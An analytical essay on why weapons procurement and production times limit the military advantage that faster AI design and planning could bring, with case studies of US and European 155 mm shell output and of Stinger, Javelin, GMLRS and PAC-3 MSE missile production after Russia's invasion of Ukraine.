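# How weapons production and procurement times limit the military advantage from AI

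## From an idea to a stockpile: where the years go

Weapons procurement, in the broad sense, is the process by which a state decides that it needs a weapon, develops it, pays for it and gets it to its forces. This usually takes years. In the United States, the expected time for a major program to deliver even an initial capability now exceeds 12 years, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Much of the early work in procurement is calculation, simulation and drafting, which AI systems do well and increasingly without help. A country with better AI might therefore design weapons and plan campaigns faster than its rivals.

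If AI made weapons design and military planning almost instant, the resulting military advantage would depend on how much sooner the state had more weapons that its troops could use. Faster planning alone adds no weapons. It helps a staff get more out of the missiles already in the depot, but the staff may also use them up faster, which is a bad tradeoff when stocks are as short as American stocks of some missiles were after the 2026 war with Iran. Faster design eventually adds weapons, but only after every later step is complete.

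### The stages

This section follows the stages of the American system because it is the best documented. Other states divide the work differently, but they all have to build and test their weapons.

A program starts with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon has to do, such as how far it must fly, what it must hit and in what weather. Writing one takes thinking, paperwork and a good deal of bargaining. AI can compare many options in a day, but somebody still has to pick one and defend the choice. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an end to the Pentagon's joint system for writing requirements. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*, the defense act for fiscal 2026 creates an accelerated replacement meant to seek solutions from industry. In June 2026 GAO thought it was too soon to see tangible results from the Pentagon's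 changes.

The next stage, the budget, is mostly waiting. The Pentagon's budget process runs by the calendar, and a cycle typically begins more than two years before the year in which the department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon's estimates typically go to the White House budget office in December, and the President's request usually reaches Congress in February. An AI system that drafted every budget document overnight would not change either date. A government in a hurry can work around the calendar by sending Congress a supplemental request or moving money that Congress has already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* reports that defenders of the process cite both options. GAO objects to the sequence as much as to the delay, because programs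 have to secure long-range funding before anyone fully understands what they are buying, and the early assumptions then prove wrong during development.

Design is the stage closest to pure thinking. Engineers calculate loads and trajectories, run simulations, draw parts and check that they fit together. If AI saves years at any stage, it will most likely be this one.

Building a prototype takes physical work and waiting for parts. Some of this can be done digitally instead, and the leading commercial companies that GAO studied combine digital prototypes with physical ones, some with 3D-printed parts. But a new technology must eventually be shown to work in hardware, which can be very slow. The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines*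 (2026) quotes GAO's finding that moving up a single level can take multiple years, and that it gets harder at higher levels.

Testing takes physical work and waiting. The team needs a range, a target, suitable weather and enough test articles, and after a failure it has to find the cause, fix it and get back in the queue. Good simulation can reduce the number of flights and help engineers choose the informative ones, but it has to be based on measurements of the real object. Qualification, which overlaps with testing, is the set of tests and approvals that a part, material, supplier or manufacturing process must pass before it can be used for a weapon. AI could shorten the paperwork, but components still have to spend as long in a hot chamber or on a vibrating table as the standard requires.

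According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a major program typically leaves development and enters procurement, in the narrow budgetary sense, when it receives an approval known as Milestone C, and its funding then comes from a different account. Congress generally approves the whole cost of a usable item in a single year, even when the work will take many. The contract stage that follows is almost all paperwork, including requests, proposals, pricing and legal review. Congress can make an exception to single-year funding for components that a manufacturer must have long before it can build the weapon. It does this by funding advance procurement, under which the department signs a separate, earlier contract for those components.

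Tooling and factory work is physical again. The manufacturer needs dies, fixtures, test stands, sometimes a new building, and people who know how to use them. The main contractor also has to wait while its suppliers ramp up to a higher production rate. Chu (1982), in *Lead Time Study*, compared three complex kinds of ammunition with three simple ones for the US Army and found that electronic components and critical raw materials drove the long delays in the complex items. Ordinary metal parts, forgings and tight tolerances contributed little. To deliver on time, one contractor had ordered components at its own risk months before it had a contract. The study is more than forty years old and its figures are out of date, but the mechanism is easy to recognize. Chu also noticed that complex items came with more engineering changes, which lengthened delivery. These changes are design work done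 during production, and AI might well reduce them by catching errors before the drawings reach the factory.

Delivery involves final assembly, acceptance tests and transport, all of which are physical work. Troops then have to learn to operate the weapon, mechanics have to learn to repair it, and spare parts have to be in stock. Training is also physical work, and it is limited by how fast people learn, although simulators help. The weapon reaches initial operational capability when the first units can both use and maintain it.

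### What a partial speed-up is worth

There is a simple formula for what happens when only some of this gets faster. Let T be the total time, p the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. The critical path is the chain of steps that fixes the finishing date. Then:

new time = T × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. Suppose a weapon takes 120 months without AI, and AI does the work on the requirement, the design and the contract ten times faster than people but changes nothing else.

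| Stage | Months before | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 10 | 1 |
| Budget | 14 | 14 |
| Design | 30 | 3 |
| Prototype | 12 | 12 |
| Testing | 18 | 18 |
| Qualification | 8 | 8 |
| Contract | 8 | 0.8 |
| Tooling, suppliers, first delivery | 16 | 16 |
| Training | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 76.8 |

The three stages that AI speeds up take 48 of the 120 months, so p is 0.4. With s at 10, the program finishes in about 77 months, a large gain of more than three and a half years. Even if AI completed those stages instantly, the program would still take 72 months, saving less than five more. Halving the time for prototype and testing would save fifteen months.

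*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, applies the same arithmetic to a case in which writing the design takes a fifth of the total time. A tool that does this part 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and even a tool that did it instantly would reach only 1.25. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a measurement, and the invented weapon above is also only an illustration. The overall speedup depends heavily on p, and people who disagree about AI and weapons are often disagreeing about the value of p.

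Someone optimistic about AI can reply that robots and better instruments will speed up the physical stages as well. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) took potential ceilings from optimistic scenarios in the literature, about 100-fold acceleration for cognitive tasks and about 25-fold for physical ones, then asked respondents what would keep real projects below them. These figures are for biomedical research and do not carry over to weapons programs. If they are applied to the table anyway, as an exercise, the 48 months of thinking and paperwork shrink to about half a month, and the 58 months of prototype, testing, qualification, tooling and training shrink to a little over two. The program then takes about 17 months. The wait for the budget, which looked minor at the start, accounts for 14 of them, and engineering cannot shorten it.

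### The critical path moves

The table assumes that each stage starts when the last one ends. Real programs run many activities at once, so p must be a share of the critical path, not of the working hours or the cost. GAO's scheduling guide, *Ten Best Practices*, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Every other activity has some float, which is how long it can slip without delaying the finish date.

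Suppose a missile needs guidance software, which takes 20 months, and a special forging die, which takes 14. Assembly cannot begin without both, so the software is on the critical path and the die has six months of float. If AI writes the software in two months, it saves 18 months on the software, but assembly starts only six months earlier because the die still takes 14. The die is now on the critical path, and speeding up the software further would not bring assembly forward unless the die could also be made faster.

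Something similar has happened with a reform unrelated to AI. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, intended to take programs no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that almost half of the programs on this route had entered it with immature technologies, which needed more time to mature than the route allowed, even with its lighter procedures.

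Overlapping the stages of development can also save time. According to GAO, the Pentagon usually develops weapons linearly, fixing requirements at the start and measuring progress against them. Leading companies work iteratively, changing requirements as they learn what works and overlapping design, validation and preparation for production. They settle on a first version with the minimum useful features and leave the rest for later ones. If AI reduces the work of redesign, this method becomes easier, and the time saved could exceed what the formula gives for design alone, since fewer faults would survive into testing.

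Designers may also use the gain for something other than saving time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to teams of AI agents, mentions the well-known counterpoint that people with faster tools often take on more work in the same period instead of finishing the old work early. A weapons bureau with very good AI might produce thirty candidate designs in the time it once took to produce three. The best of the thirty would probably be a better weapon, but it would arrive no earlier, and if the bureau wanted to flight-test ten of them, the queue at the test range would get longer.

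### From the first unit to a stockpile

So far this section has counted the time until the first unit is ready, but wars use up weapons by the hundred or the thousand. Three quantities matter from here on, and public discussion often confuses them. Lead time is the time from ordering an item to receiving it. Production rate is the number of finished units delivered per month or year. Capacity is the highest production rate that existing plant, tools, workers and suppliers allow. A factory can deliver fifty missiles every month even if each has a lead time of two years, because many orders are in progress at once.

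Official lead times and production rates depend on how they are defined. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017) defines procurement lead time on one budget form as the time from contract award to first delivery. On another form, it adds the administrative time between the start of the fiscal year and the award, so two official lead times for the same missile could differ by months. The regulation also defines three production rates. The minimum sustaining rate is enough to keep the production line and its suppliers going. The economical rate is the most efficient one with a single eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most the contractor can produce with its existing or already planned tooling, and the form has to state the number of shifts. Because the maximum rate doesn't account for suppliers' capacity, it can be higher than the rate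 at which missiles can actually be built. For example, if a factory can assemble 100 missiles a month but its supplier can make only 60 motors, the factory can complete only 60 missiles a month.

Lead time and rate are connected by Little's law, a result from the theory of queues. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, introduce it with a woman who keeps bottles of wine in a rack in her cellar. For a factory it reads:

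units in process = production rate × lead time

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* shows that the law holds exactly over a finite period, so it applies to real production records as well as to idealized queues that run forever. At 50 missiles a month and a lead time of 24 months, 1,200 missiles are in process, from raw castings to nearly finished rounds. To deliver 100 a month with the same lead time, the manufacturer and its suppliers need 2,400 in process. Someone has to pay for and store another 1,200 sets of parts. If the extra work starts today, the extra missiles begin to come out in two years.

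The law also shows the limits of better scheduling. Suppose AI planning cuts the lead time from 24 months to 18 while the plant keeps starting 50 missiles a month. The number in process falls from 1,200 to 900, and the other 300 come out early if final assembly can handle them. That one-time gain is useful in a war, but deliveries then return to 50 a month until someone adds capacity at whichever step limits output.

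Production gets easier with practice. The learning curve is the regular fall in labor or cost per unit each time cumulative output doubles. On an 80 percent curve, if the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the hundredth about 227. The same workforce can then build units faster, as long as parts keep arriving. Later doublings take longer because they require more units. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 means building another 1,000. AI may be able to supply some of the experience in advance. GAO describes how leading companies already use digital twins, virtual copies of a product or a factory, to work out the layout and the manufacturing process before production begins. If this cut the first unit from 1,000 hours to 700, and later units improved at the same pace, every unit would take 30 percent less labor, but that would not relieve a shortage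 of motors.

AI saves less time when a state wants more of a weapon it already has, because the requirement, design, prototype, testing and qualification are finished and the troops know the weapon. In the invented program, a repeat order that needs new tooling and the normal budget cycle takes 38 months: 14 for the budget, 8 for the contract, and 16 for tooling, suppliers and first delivery. The same AI that took 43 months off the new design takes about 7 off the repeat order, all from the contract stage.

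## Artillery shells: raising the output of a simple product

The 155 mm artillery shell, named for the width of the gun barrel, is the standard heavy shell of NATO armies. The usual American version, the M795, is decades old, so the very large orders that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were repeat orders for an existing design. Congress voted extra money that year, and the Pentagon settled on a target of 100,000 shells a month, but in March 2026 the United States was making about 36,000 a month.

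### Shells fired and shells made

Early in the war, Ukrainian gunners were firing about 8,000 shells a day, according to Task & Purpose. American factories were making about 14,000 a month, less than two days' supply at that rate. In March 2023, Ukrainian officials said they needed 20,000 a day for roughly 300 Western-made guns, Lawfare reports. By late 2025, Ukraine was firing around 7,000 a day and Russia 12,000, according to Ukrainian military figures quoted in The Spectator.

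American output started low because planners had not prepared for a war like this. The defense analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network (2026) that after the Cold War they expected short regional conflicts, saw no need for large inventories, and set up the industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates.

The US Army's output of 155mm shells doubled to about 28,000 a month in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and reached 40,000 in the summer of 2024. It was still 40,000 in July 2025, according to *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025). The figures for 2026 conflict. In February the Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official 'not happy' as Mesquite facility's 155mm production lags* (2026), but the Pentagon's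 Inspector General found 36,000 in March. Part of the gap may come from what was counted, because 36,000 is exactly the number of steel shell bodies that two Pennsylvania plants were making, and a Canadian plant was making about 10,000 more. Ingraham may also have been giving capacity rather than output.

The deadline for producing 100,000 155mm shells a month has slipped by more than three years. The Army first aimed for 80,000 a month by 2025, and the Pentagon then raised the target to 100,000, according to Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month*. A Pentagon plan set the deadline for October 2025. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Army was confident of meeting the target by the end of that year. By the summer the Army expected to meet it in December 2025, and in July 2025 it moved the date to the spring of 2026. The latest plan, described in Breaking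 Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal, Texas facility in the spotlight* (2026), relies partly on suppliers that the Army expects to have ready by December 2028. It also requires several existing plants to reach targets they have so far missed.

### Which part was missing

A complete round consists of a fuze, a primer, a projectile loaded with explosive, and a propelling charge (Dawoud 2024, *JPEO A&A and industry open new 155mm production facility in Illinois*). A metal-parts plant forges the hollow steel body. A loading plant fills it with explosive, often TNT, and packs it for shipment. Other factories make the fuze, which sets off the shell, and the propelling charge, which drives it out of the barrel. A 2024 briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, assumes four charges of one modern type per shell, so 100,000 shells a month would need 400,000 charges. The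 Army supplies the steel bodies to the loading contractors, who can do little if the bodies are late.

Officials have changed their minds about which of these parts is the scarcest. In May 2024 an Army official said that starting up production of explosives and propellants was still a challenge despite the funding, according to Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. The Army opened a new metal-parts plant in Mesquite, Texas, that same day, so the shortage of steel bodies presumably seemed on its way to being solved. In July 2025 an Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials more generally, Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reports. A year later the Inspector General named the steel bodies as the limiting factor, according to Army Times (2026), and the Mesquite plant had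 not yet made an acceptable one.

The Army had spent $469 million on the Mesquite plant and expected it to produce 30,000 shell bodies a month. It gave General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems the work in November 2022 without competition, as an order under the company's existing contract for a plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the Inspector General's explanation of what went wrong. The company proposed to buy machinery designed for the M107, an older and slightly shorter shell, and adapt it to the M795. The machinery was available, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than getting new M795 equipment. They knew the process was unproven and accepted the risk.

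Within seven months the company was missing milestones. The plant opened in May 2024, but its equipment could not meet the specification. In August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop for 90 days, and it later extended the order to the end of April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026), General Dynamics was preparing in June 2026 to invest $200 million of its own money and part ways with Repkon, the Turkish firm that had supplied the equipment. The Army now expects the plant to produce 20,000 shell bodies a month.

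Mesquite was the largest failure, but other plants also fell short. Scranton was making 15,000 bodies a month in March 2026 against a target of 35,000, because of trouble upgrading its equipment. The Canadian plant was making 10,000 against a target of 15,000. Only the plant in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, was on target, at 21,000. Even if Mesquite had worked perfectly, the four plants would have made only 76,000 bodies a month.

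Loading had also missed its target, but this mattered less because the supply of steel bodies was slower. Loading has some float, as described in the previous section, for as long as the bodies are late. The Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, with a modernized plant in Iowa and new ones in Kansas and Arkansas.

### Explosives and propellant

The United States stopped making TNT in July 1986, apart from briefly restarting a small line in 2005, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Before the war in Ukraine, it planned to buy some of its TNT from a factory in the east of that country, but Russia seized the factory early in the war, Deccan Herald reports. Europe had seven major TNT plants during the Cold War but was later down to one, Nitro-Chem in Poland.

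Nitro-Chem makes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, according to Defence Matters. If each shell takes 11.3 kg of explosive, the figure in The Spectator, making 100,000 shells a month requires about 13,600 tonnes a year, more than Nitro-Chem makes for all its customers. The Army has also approved TNT from Australia and India and a different explosive from an American plant, but meeting the target still depends on several suppliers expanding at once while other armies are trying to buy from them.

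In November 2024 the Army hired Repkon's American subsidiary to build a TNT plant in Graham, Kentucky, for up to $435 million. To save time, the Army awarded the contract without competition and let work start before the two sides had agreed on final terms (U.S. Army, 2024). The expected completion date was November 2028 in one contract notice (GovCon Wire, *Repkon USA Books $109M Army Contract Modification for TNT Facility Construction Services*) and February 2029 in a later one (Defence Blog, *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*).

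The table compares this plant with four others. The Arkansas dates come from Defense and Munitions and from Shephard Media's *US and Europe continue moves to boost 155mm munitions production*. The German dates come from Fiorenza's *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*.

| Plant | Product | Start | First output | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marion, Illinois | Propelling charges | Contract, September 2023 | First 5,000 charges, August 2024 | 11 months |
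| Unterlüß, Germany | Shells | Groundbreaking, early 2024 | Test production, spring 2025 | About 15 months |
| Camden, Arkansas | Loading | First contract, February 2023 | Opening, April 2025 | 26 months |
| Mesquite, Texas | Steel bodies | Contract, November 2022 | None acceptable by March 2026 | Over 40 months |
| Graham, Kentucky | TNT | Contract, November 2024 | Completion due February 2029 | 51 months |

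These times vary widely, but they are not strictly comparable, since the German time is counted from groundbreaking and a plant may not be producing when it officially opens. Marion makes a charge that the Army had used before but had not produced for over 20 years, while Repkon is building a whole chemical plant.

A production line also starts far below its full output. Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, planned to make 25,000 shells at Unterlüß in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. The first shells for Ukraine, a low five-figure number, left that line in July 2026, according to Grosswald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity*.

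Europe's worst shortage has been of nitrocellulose, the cotton-based material in propellant. In June 2025 European producers could deliver only 4,500 to 10,000 tonnes a year, far less than armies needed, according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s defence chemicals shortage ‘exposes further dependency on China’* (2025). The European Policy Centre's *Running on empty* explains that much of the imported supply came from China and that civilian plants supplying ink and lacquer makers were poorly suited to military work. France has restarted a production line, and Rheinmetall is converting a civilian plant in Germany. Rheinmetall also plans to raise gunpowder capacity at its Bavarian site from 1,700 to 4,200 tonnes a year by 2028, according to bne IntelliNews' *Rheinmetall to more than double gunpowder output at Bavaria plant* (2026).

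### Europe's million shells, and Russia's

In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months. They had delivered a little over half by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024. Governments could meet the promise partly from their own stocks, so these deliveries are a poor measure of what European factories made.

Claims about production are harder to reconcile. In 2024 the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, expected annual capacity to reach 1.5 to 1.7 million shells by the end of the year, according to EMEA Tribune. In late 2025 The Spectator reported that the EU and Britain together were still trying to raise production above one million. In the spring of 2026 the head of Rheinmetall said that his company alone had raised its artillery output from 70,000 rounds to 1.1 million, according to a Newsweek article republished in ECCI's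 *Berlin Overtakes Washington in Ammunition Production Capacity* (2026). Some of these figures probably refer to capacity rather than output. Rheinmetall has postponed its target of about 1.5 million shells a year from 2027 to 2030.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that combined American and EU shell output has grown about 1.7-fold a year since the invasion of Ukraine.

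Estimates of Russian output vary even more. Breton put it at a little under two million shells a year in 2024. The Spectator gave more than four million in late 2025, with North Korean help. Production may have grown a great deal between the two estimates, but they may also count different things, such as smaller calibers, refurbished Soviet shells, or imports. Firing 12,000 shells a day uses about 4.4 million a year, which fits the higher estimate, but some of those shells could have come from stocks. Even two million would be more than four times the American rate of March 2026. Part of the reason is that Russia has had plenty of nitrocellulose while its opponents were short of it, according to the Kyiv Independent.

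### What better AI could have shortened

With the shell's design long finished, better AI would have had to speed up the money, the contracts or the factories.

The Army had substantial funding and spent $4.5 billion on making 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). VSquare reported that delays in approving aid for Ukraine held up expansion in 2024, but these were political, and faster drafting would not have ended them.

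Faster contracting could have saved much more time at the TNT plant than at the Mesquite plant. The Mesquite contract came nine months after the invasion, so instant paperwork could have saved nine months at most. The plant then went 40 months without making a usable part. The TNT contract came almost 33 months after the invasion, although the Army relied partly on a law that Congress had passed in December 2022. If an AI system had flagged the TNT shortage on the first day of the war and prepared a contract that the Army signed three months later, the same 51 months of construction would have ended in August 2026, two and a half years earlier than now planned.

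That is probably the largest saving available in this case, but only part of it would be due to AI. American officials already knew that the country had no TNT plant and that one of its foreign suppliers was in eastern Ukraine. AI could have produced a more detailed argument for a domestic plant, and sooner, but officials would still have had to decide to spend more than $400 million on it.

Better engineering analysis might have helped at Mesquite before the Army signed. A simulation could have tested whether M107 machinery would form M795 bodies within tolerance, but the process was unproven, so there would have been little data to check the simulation against. Once the machines were in place, AI might have found the faults faster, especially since the Army had advertised the plant's ability to capture digital data. It is hard to judge how much faster, because the Inspector General's published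 report leaves out the specific faults. The eventual remedy was to replace the equipment, which takes as long as the manufacturer needs to build, install and prove new machines.

AI could also have helped the Army see sooner that the plan was failing. The Army sent its first formal letter about delays at Mesquite in June 2023, but in July 2026 it was still setting up the suppliers meant to replace part of the lost output. A credible forecast in 2023 that Mesquite would produce nothing for three years would have been a strong argument for ordering a second line then. The Army would have risked paying for a plant it didn't need, and the second line would still have taken years to build, but construction would have started earlier.

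Automation can raise a plant's output once the plant is built. On July 15, 2026, the Army broke ground on a complex in Iowa to replace a loading line from the Second World War (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). The design includes heavy automation and real-time monitoring, which should make work with explosives safer and faster, but builders first have to put up 13 buildings.

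## Four missiles sent to Ukraine: why some production lines grew and others did not

With funding approved after the invasion, the Army nearly tripled its output of artillery shells in about two years, but missed its larger target. Production of the guided missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine, which contain motors, seekers and circuit boards, grew very unevenly. The Pentagon reported that output of one missile had more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the manufacturer of another was still struggling to restart its production line.

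In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, Bryce Loidolt (2025), a researcher at the National Defense University, compared four missiles sent to Ukraine to find out why production grew for some and not for others. He was studying surges, which are increases in weapons output during a crisis without converting the civilian economy to war production. In September 2024 the Pentagon had published a list of production increases alongside the $5.3 billion it had invested in capacity, implying that the money had caused the increases. The list left out weapons whose output had stagnated, so it could not show why some surges fail.

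The Stinger is a shoulder-fired missile that shoots down helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and the Javelin is a portable anti-tank missile. GMLRS, the Guided Multiple Launch Rocket System, is a rocket that hits ground targets about 70 km away, and the PAC-3 MSE is the most advanced interceptor for the Patriot air defense system. Loidolt chose these four because Ukraine received all of them before 2024 and because officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to speed up production. The Army manages all four, so differences between the armed services cannot explain the results. He warns that the four are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable.

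| Missile | Purchases before the war | Change in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | None by the US Army for 18 years | Stagnated |
| Javelin | Just enough, with foreign orders, to sustain the line | Up 14 percent |
| GMLRS | Over 26,000 in 2017–2021, including foreign orders | Up 40 percent |
| PAC-3 MSE | Over 1,000 by the US Army in 2015–2021 | Up over 100 percent |

For each missile, Loidolt traced Army purchases from 2002 to 2024 and the maximum and single-shift production rates in the Army's budget documents. These rates measure capacity, not deliveries. The percentages from the Pentagon's list may also describe capacity. The Javelin's 14 percent matches a rise from the 2,100 a year reported by Army Technology to the 2,400 in Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* (2025). Lockheed, which makes the missile with Raytheon, calls the 2,400 a production capacity.

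Loidolt's article gives GMLRS output in 2024 as 14,000 a month, which is almost certainly a misprint for 14,000 a year. At 14,000 a month, the factory would have needed less than two months to make all the rockets the Army and foreign customers bought in the five years before the war.

### The Stinger: a fast contract and a slow missile

Before the war, the Army had no pressing reason to buy Stingers because its stocks were full and it was already looking for a successor. According to the U.S. Army's *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability*, technicians were extending the shelf life of 1,426 Army missiles and 1,168 Marine Corps missiles by ten years. Loidolt found that Raytheon had started and stopped the production line seven times to fill foreign orders, but that the foreign customers had supplied many of the rare old parts themselves. Raytheon could therefore assemble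 an occasional batch without suppliers who could support steady production.

The United States has since sent Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers. On May 1, 2022, the Pentagon received money to replace them. Loidolt says it issued an order within 20 days, while Inside Defense reports that the contract was awarded on May 25. The contract, worth about $625 million, was for 1,300 missiles. Like the later TNT plant contract, it let work start before the final terms were agreed. The original estimate was that production could resume in 2023, but the Pentagon and Raytheon later expected no deliveries from this order until at least mid-2026.

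Some of the electronics in the missile's seeker, the part that finds the target, were no longer on the market. This problem, called obsolescence, means that parts must be replaced or redesigned. Army Recognition reported that Raytheon's chief executive had described the shortage in April 2022, before the Army placed the order. One affected component was the Dual Detector Assembly, a sensor with infrared and ultraviolet detectors. An Army spokesperson told Janes that the new version would have the same physical and functional attributes as the old one but would still have to pass qualification tests. Missiles with the new sensor were due from 2026, and until then Raytheon could use up its stock of old sensors.

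Workers assemble the Stinger by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Raytheon brought back retired employees in their 70s to teach the current staff and put old equipment back into service, according to AVweb's *Seniors Guide New Missile Production For Ukraine*.

Motors were also in short supply. The Stinger needs one motor to eject it from the tube and another to carry it to the target. Aerojet Rocketdyne had made both for more than 30 years, but it had closed the plant that produced most of them and moved the work to Arkansas in 2007, according to L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger propulsion contract will support Raytheon's* (2024). The company announced its contract to supply the motors in March 2024, about 22 months after the Army had ordered the missiles.

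The planned completion date for the Army's Stinger order is the end of June 2026, 49 months after the order. An AI system that wrote the contract instantly would have saved at most 24 days, because the contracting was already quick. Faster contracting can save more time in other cases. According to GAO's *Ukraine*, Army officials said that flexible rules for multiyear contracts had saved them about a year of administrative work.

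Other replacement orders also show a long gap between signing and payment. Congress appropriated $45.78 billion to replace weapons sent from U.S. stocks. By June 30, 2026, the Pentagon had committed nearly all of it, but $23.24 billion of that was still unpaid, according to the Lead IG (2026) report to Congress by the inspectors general who oversee the aid. This suggests that filling the orders took longer than signing the contracts, although payment is an imperfect measure of delivery and some of the orders were fairly recent.

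Stinger output has risen since the period Loidolt studied, but it is unclear how many new missiles the Army has received. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that the Army was raising combined production and refurbishment to 60 missiles a month in 2025, 50 percent more than in 2023 (FDD 2025). Even if all 60 were new, replacing 3,000 missiles would take more than four years. The think tank expected deliveries to the Army to increase significantly in 2026.

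In July 2026, Raytheon (2026) announced that it was working to double production with European partners. The German company Diehl Defence will make the guidance section, and final assembly will take place in the Netherlands. The announcement gave no delivery figures, so it does not show whether the 1,300 missiles arrived on time. In *Sustaining the Stinger* (2026), Forecast International still described a backlog that month and expected NATO's replenishment to take years.

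The Army has moved its development money to the Stinger's successor. It wants to buy 11,000 of the new missiles starting in fiscal 2028 (Trevithick, 2026, *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search*), and in August 2026 it was still inviting more companies to compete. The replacement Stingers may therefore reach American depots only a couple of years before their successor does.

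### The lines that were already running

The Javelin was still in production in 2022, but barely. The Army office in charge said the program needed orders from the Army, the other services and foreign buyers combined to reach its minimum sustaining rate. The manufacturer wanted to double production and thought this might take "a couple years". The Army bought more than 2,000 missiles in May 2022 alone, and in 2023 it signed a three-year deal worth up to $7 billion. But the motor supplier fell behind, workers were hard to find, and the factories needed new tools and test equipment. Loidolt notes that in the Army's data the Javelin's maximum production rate fell after the invasion, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 14 percent increase.

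The larger increase came later. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin was still at 2,400 a year and aimed for 3,960 by late 2026. Most of the work it described was on 24 test stations at three sites, including a model that can check four seekers at once instead of one. Lockheed Martin's *Javelin Media Kit* gives the latest figure, a capacity of 3,000 a year at the plant in Troy, Alabama, with suppliers still catching up. After more than four years, capacity has grown 43 percent from the 2,100 the program started with, well short of doubling.

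GMLRS production was in better shape when the war began. Large orders had given the program office and the manufacturer time to find problems and fix some of them. They had bought a lifetime supply of a specialized guidance chip before it went out of production, and by 2021 the manufacturer was building up a second supplier of rocket motors. Even so, motors ran short, and at the end of 2023 the Army still had to update the guidance set because of obsolete parts.

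The PAC-3 MSE had the most thorough preparation. Its program office kept a schedule for redesigning parts and considered the risk of obsolescence when choosing them. Lockheed Martin began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, when Ukraine urgently needed interceptors. Before the invasion, the company had planned to make 500 missiles a year. It later reached 550, so most of the increase had been planned before the war. In April 2026 the Army awarded the company another $4.7 billion to speed up production (Ames, 2026, *U.S. Army advances accelerated PAC-3 MSE production through contract action*).

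### Do earlier purchases explain the difference?

Loidolt argues that purchases before the crisis, and the investments that came with them, explain which missiles' production surged. Regular orders pay for factory space, keep suppliers in business and help show which parts will soon be unavailable. All four missiles fit this explanation, but four cases are few, and other explanations are possible.

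Complexity is the easiest explanation to rule out. The PAC-3 MSE is a more complicated missile than the Javelin, yet its output grew much faster.

Spending during the crisis is a more serious rival explanation. By January 2024 the Pentagon had put $101 million of the replacement money into expanding Stinger production, $78 million into the Javelin and $121 million into GMLRS, according to GAO. These differences are so small that they are unlikely to explain why GMLRS production grew and Stinger production did not. The explanation is harder to dismiss for the PAC-3 MSE, because Loidolt reports $755 million in Ukraine-related spending on it, although that figure may cover more than factory improvements. This money may have helped the manufacturer pass its target of 500, but it could not have paid for a factory expansion that began three years before the invasion.

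Expected future orders match which production lines grew almost as well as past purchases do. In April 2024 the Pentagon planned multiyear contracts for GMLRS and the PAC-3 MSE but not for the Stinger or the Javelin, and officials told GAO that some older programs did not have enough years left to benefit from one. A manufacturer that expects ten more years of orders has good reason to build a bigger factory, whatever it sold in the past. The Army also buys more of the missiles it intends to keep, so past purchases may partly reflect expected future ones. The Javelin is some evidence against this explanation, because a deal worth up to $7 billion did not quickly raise output.

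A shortage of rocket motors may explain much of the Javelin's trouble. Its production line was open and it had orders, but its motor supplier could not keep up, while the GMLRS program had begun to develop a second source of motors. Judson (2025), in *L3Harris breaks ground on new rocket motor plant in Virginia*, reported that the Javelin's supplier broke ground in May 2025 on an expansion in Virginia intended primarily for that missile. Loidolt can reply that larger Javelin orders before the war would have exposed the supplier's weakness sooner. That seems plausible but is difficult to test with only four types of missile to compare.

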